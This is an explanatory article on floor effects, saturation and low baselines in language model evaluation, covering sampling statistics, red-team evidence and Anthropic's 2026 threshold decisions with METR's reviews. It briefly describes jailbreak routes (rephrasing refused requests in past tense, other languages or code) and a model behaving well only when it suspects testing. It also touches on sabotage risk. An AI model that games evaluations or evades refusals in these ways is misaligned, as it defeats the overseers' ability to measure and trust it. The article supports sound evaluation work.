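# Floor effects, saturation and low baselines in language model evaluation

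## What floor and ceiling effects are, and the arithmetic behind them

A floor effect occurs when scores bunch at the lowest value a test can give, so the test can't show differences below that point. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. Psychologists have dealt with both for decades, and both are now common in language model evaluation. Developers, regulators and researchers use evaluations to decide which of two models is better, whether a change in training helped, and whether a model is safe to release. When nearly all scores are 0 percent, or nearly all are 100 percent, two models can differ in ability and still get almost the same score.

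Capability tests measure whether a model can do something, such as solve a mathematics problem or find a software flaw, and their scores tend to reach the ceiling as models improve. Propensity tests measure how often a model does something it could have refrained from, such as deceiving a user, and their scores often start at the floor because developers train models not to misbehave. Researchers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what a score at either end means. Some treat it as a result in its own right, some would retire the test, and others blame the scoring rule, the task difficulty or the sampling method.

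### Tests, items and scales

Suppose a psychologist gives an adult IQ test to a class of four-year-olds. Each question is an item, and the items with their scoring rules make up the test. If she adds a memory test and a drawing test under the same plan, she has a battery. Most of the children miss nearly every item and score near the floor, the lowest score the test can report, which is around IQ 40 on many adult tests. One child may know twice as many words as another and still get the same score, so publishers make separate tests with easier items for young children. University students who took one of those tests would bunch at the ceiling, the highest score it can report.

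*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers. One generated problem is an item, the 2,000 problems in one language form a test, and the 15 languages form a battery. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, solved 38.6 percent of the English problems and 0.4 percent of the Icelandic ones. Among the top models, Gemma 3 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B scored 96.5 and 96.4 percent in English, but averaged 90.7 and 73.2 percent over the other fourteen languages. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the English scores, though much of it may reflect knowledge of the languages rather than of arithmetic.

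The baseline rate is how often a model shows a behaviour before any treatment or change. If a model sabotages one coding task in a thousand before a new round of training, its baseline rate of sabotage is 0.1 percent. The chance level is the average score from random guessing, which is 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test.

How much bunching counts as a floor or ceiling effect is a matter of convention. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version of Adult Food Preferences Questionnaire (FPQ-Adult)* applies a cutoff used for health questionnaires, under which an effect is present if at least 15 percent of respondents have the lowest or highest possible score. Language model testers check for the same problem with other measures, such as the saturation index for whole benchmarks and item information for single questions.

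### Zero, chance and a broken grader

A low score can come about in ways that call for quite different responses.

A score of zero on an open-ended test means the tester saw no successes, or no instances of the behaviour being tested. The true rate may be zero, or small but above zero.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent, so the effective floor is well above zero. A model that knows 4 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will average 28 percent. With 200 questions, the ordinary run-to-run error at that level is about 3 points, so a tester can easily mistake this model for one that knows nothing. Tests without answer options can also have a chance level. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measures whether an agent makes the same sequence of tool calls when the language of the task changes. With only five tools to choose from,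 unrelated sequences agreed about 56 percent of the time, and up to 95 percent of the time for the shortest sequences. Correcting for this chance agreement reversed the consistency ranking of two smaller models.

A broken grader or output format can also hold scores down. Enevoldsen and colleagues ran the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. It solved 44.8 percent of the English problems with reasoning off and 1.4 percent with it on. The drop occurred because, with reasoning on, the model returned a nearly empty answer in 95 percent of cases, and the scoring rule counts any answer without a readable number as wrong. The researchers left that configuration out of their statistical model, along with a small EuroLLM model that exceeded its length limit in 54 percent of cases. They kept Apertus 70B, which scored 22.7 percent in English and averaged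 58.5 percent in the other languages. English made up about 40 percent of its training data, so something other than arithmetic ability probably lowered its English score.

Testers can quantify some of these faults. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes an audit of answers that a length limit had cut off. The audit multiplies the share of truncated answers by the gap in pass rate between truncated and complete ones, which gives an upper bound on how much truncation could have shifted the score. The bound was below 0.04 for all but one combination of model and task type. The exception reached 0.10 because the model tended to repeat accent marks endlessly, not because the limit was too low.

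The same doubt arises at the ceiling. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), language models acting as judges gave bunched scores to reference texts, which could mean that the texts were all good or that the judges could not tell good from bad. When some of the judges scored real system outputs for translation and summarization, each gave a lower average and a wider spread, so the bunching came from the reference texts.

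### The sampling error of a rate

Assume now that the grader works. A model shows some behaviour on a share p of all prompts of a certain kind, and a tester draws n of those prompts at random. The measured rate will vary around p from one run to the next, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 prompts and a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, a fourteenth of the rate. With a true rate of 0.5 percent, it is 0.5 points, as large as the rate itself. The second error is smaller in absolute terms only because p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero at both ends of the scale, where almost every trial comes out the same way.

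In practice the tester does not know p and uses the observed rate instead. If that rate is zero, the formula gives an error of zero, whether the test had ten answers or ten thousand.

A small error bar on a score near zero doesn't show that the test is sensitive. The error bar measures how well the score would repeat, and a useless score can repeat exactly. A grader that marked every answer wrong, for example, would have no sampling error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a real case while measuring the noise of language model judges. He asked each judge to score the same answers several times, and 99.8 percent of the repeats were byte-identical because the service was returning stored replies, which made the judges appear to have almost no noise.

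*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction a routine part of choosing benchmarks. It defines noise as how much a model's score varies between the last checkpoints of its training, and signal as the largest score gap between any two models of similar scale. A benchmark needs a high ratio of signal to noise, so low noise alone is not enough. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the noise was very small, but the scores of the paper's 25 one-billion-parameter models were too close together to compare the models.

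A worsening floor effect can make a tester more confident that two groups are equal when they actually differ. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson, 2019) simulated pairs of groups whose underlying difference stayed the same as both groups moved step by step toward the floor. For several kinds of data, the measured difference shrank toward zero while its confidence interval narrowed, so procedures designed to detect equality began to detect it wrongly. For some kinds of data, taking logarithms first fixed this, and the interval widened near the floor, as it should.

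### What zero events in n trials allows

A better question than "what is the error bar?" is "how high could the true rate be, given that nothing happened?" If the rate is p, the chance that all n trials come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5 percent and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the answer is very nearly

p = 3/n.

If a model completes n test prompts without a failure, the upper bound on its true failure rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. After 200 such prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 prompts without a failure, and 0.01 percent takes 30,000. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble the ones of interest. Two hundred rewordings of a single question count as far fewer than 200 independent trials, and good answers to polite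 questions are weak evidence about how the model handles hostile ones.

In Enevoldsen and colleagues' data, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got none of the 100 original Icelandic problems right. They report an interval of 0 to 3.7 percent, using a formula slightly more cautious than 3/n. The same model scored 0.4 percent on the 2,000 generated problems, or about eight right answers, so its accuracy was low but not zero.

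Floor effects distort comparisons between models more than they distort single scores. Suppose one model misbehaves on 0.1 percent of prompts and another on 0.5 percent, and each is tested on 200 prompts. The probability of seeing no misbehavior is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82 percent, for the first model and 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37 percent, for the second. The probability that both score zero is the product of these, about 30 percent, even though the second model misbehaves five times as often as the first.

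The remaining 70 percent of runs are not much better. In about 7 percent of all runs, the better-behaved model shows more misbehaviour than the worse one. When the difference is in the right direction, it is usually one or two incidents. A standard significance test would require at least six incidents against none, which these two models would produce in fewer than one run in a thousand. A tester would need roughly 3,000 prompts per model to detect the difference four times in five.

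The same arithmetic applies at the ceiling, with errors in place of incidents. If two models with true accuracies of 99.9 and 99.5 percent each answer 200 questions, both will get a perfect score about 30 percent of the time. A perfect score on 200 questions is also compatible with a true accuracy of 98.5 percent, so a model that gets one could make anywhere from a handful of errors to 15,000 over a million cases.

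### Odds and log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit near the ends of the scale. A drop of 0.1 percentage points barely changes a rate of 50 percent, but it eliminates a behaviour that occurs 0.1 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore often work with odds, p/(1 − p), which is the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rate of 50 percent corresponds to odds of 1, and 80 percent to odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at 50 percent and runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it has no floor or ceiling. Multiplying the odds by four adds about 1.39 to the log-odds, whatever the starting rate.

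What that step looks like in percent depends entirely on where it starts.

| Rate before | Rate after the odds rise fourfold | Change in points | Expected cases in 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 | 10 → 35 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 100 → 160 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 | 180 → 195 |
| 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3 | 199.2 → 199.8 |

A tester with 200 prompts will almost certainly detect the effect in the middle row but is very unlikely to detect it in the top or bottom row.

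Log-odds are a convenient scale, but a given treatment is not guaranteed to multiply the odds by the same factor at every baseline. The stretching also assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100 percent. On a four-option test, guessing puts the floor at 25 percent, and if some questions are ambiguous, the ceiling is below 100. Differences in raw log-odds will still be compressed near those limits.

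### How a floor creates a false interaction

An interaction is an effect whose size depends on another variable, as when a treatment works only on model B. Researchers like to claim interactions of this kind because they seem to reveal something about the model.

Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of deception by four in any model. Model A starts with a deception rate of 0.1 percent and model B with 50 percent. With 200 prompts before and 200 after, model B goes from about 100 deceptive answers to about 160, a rise of six or seven standard errors. Model A will most likely go from none to none or from none to one. A tester who concludes that the treatment affects only model B would be wrong, because it multiplied the odds by four in both models. The apparent interaction comes entirely from the different baselines.

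Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described the general problem for memory research. In his hypothetical experiment, people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under one of two conditions, and recall drops more between the two delays in the second condition. Whether this means people forget faster in that condition depends on how recall probability relates to the quality of what they have stored, and nobody knows that curve. Loftus drew four possible curves. Forgetting was faster in the second condition with two of them, equally fast in both conditions with the third, and slower in the second condition with the fourth. If we know only that better memory gives higher recall, an interaction can safely be interpreted only if it is a crossover, meaning that the order of the conditions flips.

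He assumed for simplicity that no probability was exactly 0 or 1. The problem is worse at a hard floor, where different underlying levels give the same score and no change of scale can separate them.

"Works only on model B" is an especially misleading pattern because it looks safe under Loftus's classification. If the treatment truly does nothing to model A, no change of scale can remove the interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, put such cases in a separate category, "borderline nonremovable". Calling the interaction nonremovable requires accepting that one effect is exactly zero, and tests have very little power to establish that when performance is at chance or at the ceiling. Of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found four that clearly crossed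 over. When they showed invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, four spotted the problem.

In a recent study of language models, Enevoldsen and colleagues report that larger models narrow the gap between languages with plenty of training text and languages with little. Some narrowing is inevitable if the larger models have no room left to improve in English. In an appendix check, they attribute between a quarter and a third of the interaction to the ceiling, with the coefficient shrinking from −0.265 to −0.188. They had already done the analysis in log-odds, but this did not remove the problem.

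When scores are graded, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, a ceiling can also create a false difference between groups. In *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, Liu and Wang (2020) simulated two groups with the same true average but different spreads, and cut both off at a ceiling that 20 percent of the narrower group reached. The ceiling clipped more of the wider group's scores, so that group's average fell below the other's. The t-test, a standard method for comparing two averages, should have given a false positive in 5 percent of runs. It gave one in 12 percent with 50 scores per group and in 33 percent with 200. Discarding the scores at the ceiling, as some researchers do, raised the rate with 200 scores per group to 93 percent. Of the published studies they reviewed, 57 percent of those using t-tests and 70 percent of those using ANOVA, which extends the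 comparison to several groups, had treated the clipped scores as true ones.

When the spreads were equal, the false alarm rate stayed near 5 percent and the ceiling mostly made real differences look smaller. Šimkovic and colleagues similarly found that in two-by-two designs, a strong floor hid real interactions and main effects, while under a weak floor the standard test on raw scores sometimes showed an interaction that they had not put into the data.

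The Tobit model corrects for clipped scores by treating a score at the floor as "this low or lower" and estimating the hidden part of the distribution from the shape of the rest. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor*, extend it to before-and-after comparisons and to interactions. The model needs a fair number of scores above the floor, and it is suitable only when the values behind the floor scores could be lower than the scores recorded. Wang and Li point out that some zeros are true values, such as the alcohol consumption of a person who doesn't drink. Applying the correction to non-drinkers would produce differences between them that don't exist.

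## The view that a score of zero or near 100 percent is itself a result

Some zeros, like the non-drinkers', are true values. On one view, a score at either end of a valid test's scale is therefore a finding like any other, and testers should report it instead of treating it as a fault in the test.

The view is easiest to defend for scores near 100 percent. A test meant to check whether people meet a standard, rather than to rank them, can still do its job when most of them pass, as a driving exam does. A company choosing a model for technical support has much the same need as a driving examiner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer fix a fault. Opus 4.6 scored 99.3 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 98.7 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 98.0 percent. These scores are nearly useless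 for ranking the three models, but the company can conclude from them that any of the three can handle this kind of task.

A score near 100 percent can mislead if the test measures something other than what its users suppose. Opus 4.6 scored 99.8 percent on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, but Anthropic was concerned that leaked answers in the training data had inflated the score. The model also scored close to 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but it had 30 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. Under that rule, a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 96 percent of the challenges. The Cybench score therefore shows that the model can solve nearly all of the challenges, but not that it can solve them reliably.

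A score of zero on a test for misbehaviour is evidence that the misbehaviour is uncommon, because a few hundred prompts would probably have exposed it if it happened often. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong this evidence is for red-team tests, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kaur accepts most of the criticism of current red-team tests but thinks it an overreaction to call them worthless, and compares them to early drug trials. Early drug approvals relied on small trials in which nobody had seen side effects. After thalidomide and other disasters, regulators kept the trials but required them to be large enough for the claims they supported.

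Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies stand to gain if people conclude that testing is worth doing. But the mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after n clean prompts. Kaur asks how far the same result should shift belief between two specific hypotheses. The model gives harmful answers to a share p of the prompts under the "elevated risk" hypothesis, and to a share p/2 under the "acceptable risk" hypothesis. Kaur chose to halve the rate because developers' safety reports claim that improvement most often.

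The chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a zero result:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The tester multiplies the prior odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio Λ to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely whether the risk was elevated or acceptable, so the odds stay the same. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of elevated risk and so doubles the odds of acceptable risk.

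With p at 1 percent, each clean answer multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The combined factor is about 0.5 after 138 clean answers and 0.1 after 458, a tenfold change in favour of safety. Clean answers to all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, would change the odds nearly fourteenfold.

If p is 0.1 percent, the same 520 clean answers give a ratio of only 0.77. A tester who started at even odds would then be 56 percent confident in the safer hypothesis.

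Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio τ. For a halved rate, it is approximately

n = −2 ln(τ)/p,

so a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur's exact figures are as follows.

| Change in the odds of safety | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
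| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, she should demand evidence that changes those odds a hundredfold. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for this at a harm rate of 1 percent but far too few at 0.1 percent.

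Every tester has a budget, and the budget sets a rate below which clean results stop being useful. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 prompts, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000, even for a tester who only wants to double the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is rarer than this, since the true rates for things like help with biological weapons are contested and largely unmeasured. But where a rate may be that low, Kaur would have developers stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. (Methods for estimating very rare events exist, but they use more information than a count of clean prompts.)

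One alternative is a better attack. Suppose a team of experts could break 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. If the team could also break 85 percent of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would shift the odds by less than that. These rates are invented, but they show why a high attack success rate is not enough to make a clean result meaningful. The rates apply to whole campaigns, so a hundred messages from an expert, each adapted to the last reply, count as one trial.

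In the table, "safety" means only that the harm rate is p/2 rather than p. At the 1 percent level, the "acceptable" model still gives a harmful answer to 5,000 prompts in a million. The number of clean prompts needed also depends on the alternative harm rate. If that rate were exactly zero, 69 clean prompts would double the odds, rather than 138.

Kaur's comparison between a clean result and a single failure needs similar care. With 520 prompts and a harm rate p of 1 percent, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. But both results favor the safer hypothesis at that rate, because a model with a 1 percent rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520. The clean result outweighs a failure that points toward danger only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. At lower rates, the failure is the stronger evidence.

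Even so, the calculation supports the view that a score of zero can be a respectable result about one model, even when it is useless for comparing two. At a harm rate of 1 percent, a tester needs nearly 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one model produces harmful output half as often as another. A run of 458 prompts with no harmful output is enough to justify a tenfold shift in the odds of a claim about a single model.

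### What the calculation takes for granted

Like the 3/n rule, Kaur's formula assumes independent prompts, but many benchmarks include variants of the same request. If answers within a family of variants are correlated, n prompts carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the family size and ρ the correlation. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153. That is still enough to double the odds at a 1 percent harm rate, but far too few to change them tenfold.

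Repeated sampling can also lead readers to confuse the share of prompts that produce a bad response with the share of responses that are bad. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases about half of the responses were bad. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that can produce a bad response. How often users would receive a bad response depends on the rate per response, which cannot be calculated from the published figures.

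The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because p is the rate at which a particular grader flags answers. A stricter grader also flags borderline cases, which raises p and reduces the number of prompts needed but changes what the result measures. If a grader never flags anything, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however many prompts the tester runs. This is why Kaur asks testers to report a positive control, meaning how often their procedure catches a model known to have the behaviour.

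As with the 3/n rule, the prompts must also resemble real use. If they leave out a kind of request that the model handles badly, even a million clean answers put no limit on the harm rate in deployment. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. In text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 among themselves and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The comparison is limited evidence because most ordinary users aren't trying to misuse the model, so the prompts could be far from ordinary traffic and still close to real attacks. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

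Other researchers have got models to comply by putting a refused request in the past tense, in another language or in code, so a clean result on the original wording may show only that the model has learned to refuse that wording.

These problems get worse if a model can tell when it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it suspects an evaluation, its answers all depend on one decision. The ten-thousandth clean answer then adds almost no evidence to the first, though Kaur's formula would still give an enormous shift in the odds.

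### Tests that can only rule a danger out

Low scores on capability tests can be much stronger evidence against a danger than clean results on propensity tests, provided that the capability tests measure a skill the danger requires. Someone who can't swim 50 metres can't swim the English Channel, but watching someone swim 50 metres again and again won't show whether they can swim the Channel.

Developers call tests of this kind rule-out tests. One of Anthropic's consists of scaled-down versions of research projects its staff have worked on. The company reasons that a model unable to do most of them could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. A score below 0.6 therefore rules out that level of ability, while a score above 0.6 only means the company has to look more closely.

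Likelihood ratios measure this asymmetry. If 95 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones would pass a coding test, a failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of 19. If models then improve until 90 percent of the harmless ones also pass, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.06, and almost every new model passes. The test is still valid and its items are unchanged, but the tester learns almost nothing from running it.

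A developer can also change the threshold between "ruled out" and "not ruled out". In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts use a model to help write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders count the critical errors out of a possible 18. The company originally planned to treat an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to what would work in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change made no difference for that model. If a group using a later model averaged 3 errors, the result would count as a warning under the original threshold but not under the new one.

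### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to show that it had found and reduced the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own.

Anthropic could no longer rule this out with most of the automated tests it had built for that purpose. The model sped up low-level code 427-fold, when a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. It made a training program for a small language model run 34 times as fast, against a threshold of four. On the scaled-down research projects it scored 0.61, just over the threshold of 0.6. It missed the target on the harder part of a compiler-writing task and on the hard version of a forecasting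 task. It also solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 difficult software problems, just under the 22.5 that an earlier checkpoint required.

Anthropic called most of these tests saturated, meaning that the model had passed the rule-out thresholds, though not all the scores were near the top of their scales. A score of 0.61 leaves plenty of room to compare models, but it is already too high to rule out the danger.

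A low score rules out a danger only if the testers have brought out the model's full ability. On the speedup task, the best result with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software and tools around the model) was a 190-fold speedup, and an experimental scaffold more than doubled that. A tester who had only the standard scaffold would have underestimated the model's ability.

Because the tests were of little use, Anthropic based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, given three months of work on scaffolding and tools, the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with these, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had been thinking of an easier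 or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final count as 0 of 16.

Staff did give substantive reasons for doubt, saying that the model struggled to manage a week of loosely specified work, revise its plans and keep track of a large codebase. Anthropic placed the model in a "gray zone" and expected that near-future models would probably cross the threshold. As a precaution, it prepared a sabotage risk report as if the model had already crossed it.

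METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report. Its most serious objection concerns the answer options in the employee survey that replaced the saturated tests. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, which gave the survey a floor effect of its own. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45 percent. METR recommended adding an option for "very unlikely", below 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

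METR also thought the wording might have nudged people toward low answers. At the start of the survey, staff read that their replies would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only summaries of them. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

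The count of zero was doubtful. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50 percent and one unknown. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered below 50 percent, that would be compatible with up to 17 percent of the staff thinking otherwise.

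METR also raised a broader problem with the threshold. Ruling out full automation would not rule out the danger of AI speeding up research enormously, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but its own evaluations persuaded it, along with the fact that after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. In a separate March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) had also given weight to several weeks of deployment without a major incident.

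This argument also treats a clean result as evidence, but the result comes from public use rather than a test set. It is fairly strong for automated research, because a user who automated a scientific field would have good reason to announce it. It is weaker for sabotage, because few people would be in a position to report a model that sabotaged work successfully.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

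Anthropic soon changed both its policy and the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which relies heavily on published risk reports and outside review, took effect on 24 February, the same month as the Opus 4.6 release. Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July, and its *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February.

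Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the new threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this speedup, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

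The pace of progress has no ceiling, so it cannot saturate and stop being useful as the automated tests did, but it is harder to measure. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the report's unpublished version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not. The estimate of 1.97 was too close to the threshold for either answer to be very secure.

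On the same day, METR published a wider assessment, which AP (2026) summarized as finding that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

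Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended version of its stock-market prospectus. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card's concerns a single model and the prospectus's concerns the direction of the company's research.

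The February verdict on Opus 4.6 was about whether one model could replace one junior researcher, while the November statement was about whether AI was doubling the company's pace, so the second doesn't show that the first was wrong. The episode does show that test scores can arrive late, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark reveals it. Anthropic admitted in a 2 November version of the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. A threshold that counts expectations lets the company act earlier, but the decision then depends on forecasts, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

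Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

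## The view that a saturated benchmark has stopped measuring

Researchers who use benchmarks to compare models are less accepting of scores near 100 percent, because they think a benchmark is worth keeping only while it distinguishes between models. They want benchmark owners to keep checking how much the best models' scores differ, and to retire a benchmark when its scores no longer distinguish those models.

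In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues gathered published results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, and sorted 1,079 of the longer score histories by shape. In 460 of them, the record score kept rising. In 378 it soon came close to its final level and then hardly moved, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump. A flat stretch can look the same whether the test has no room left for improvement, researchers have lost interest, or nobody has found a better method yet.

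### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores and those scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve, the benchmark is only stagnated. The definition does not include human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ clearly from one another.

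Scores on a stagnated benchmark may start rising again. The conference slides for Akhtar and Reuel's *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, where a breakthrough in model design ended the stagnation. Anyone who had retired the test during the plateau would have missed the jump. This can't happen on a saturated benchmark, because a better model has no higher score to reach.

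Akhtar and colleagues don't consider saturation bad in itself, since high scores on a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when scores bunch together for some other reason, such as too few test items.

### How the saturation index works

To put a number on bunching, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. They chose five because most of the leaderboards list five to seven recent, strong models. The noise in the gap between the two scores is approximately

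SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/m),

which is the usual standard error of a rate, extended to the difference between two rates. Here m is the effective number of items. Dividing the gap by its noise gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²).

If the five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 "very low", up to 0.3 "low", up to 0.7 "moderate", up to 0.9 "high", and higher values "very high".

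The unusual term is m, which by default is the square root of the number of items, so a test with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the researchers did not want the few very large ones to dominate the results.

This choice can change the index for the same leaderboard from "high" to "low". Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 93. With 32 effective items, the noise is 6.0 points, R is 0.34 and the index is 0.89, or "high". With all 1,000 items, the noise is 1.1 points, R is 1.88 and the index is 0.03, or "low".

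The table applies both versions to this example and to four real benchmarks. MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions. LiveBench is a general test whose owners regularly add new questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, best to fifth-best | Index with √n items | Index with all n items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
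| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| Invented example | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 0.89, high | 0.03, low |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77, high | under 0.001, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22, low | almost 0, very low |

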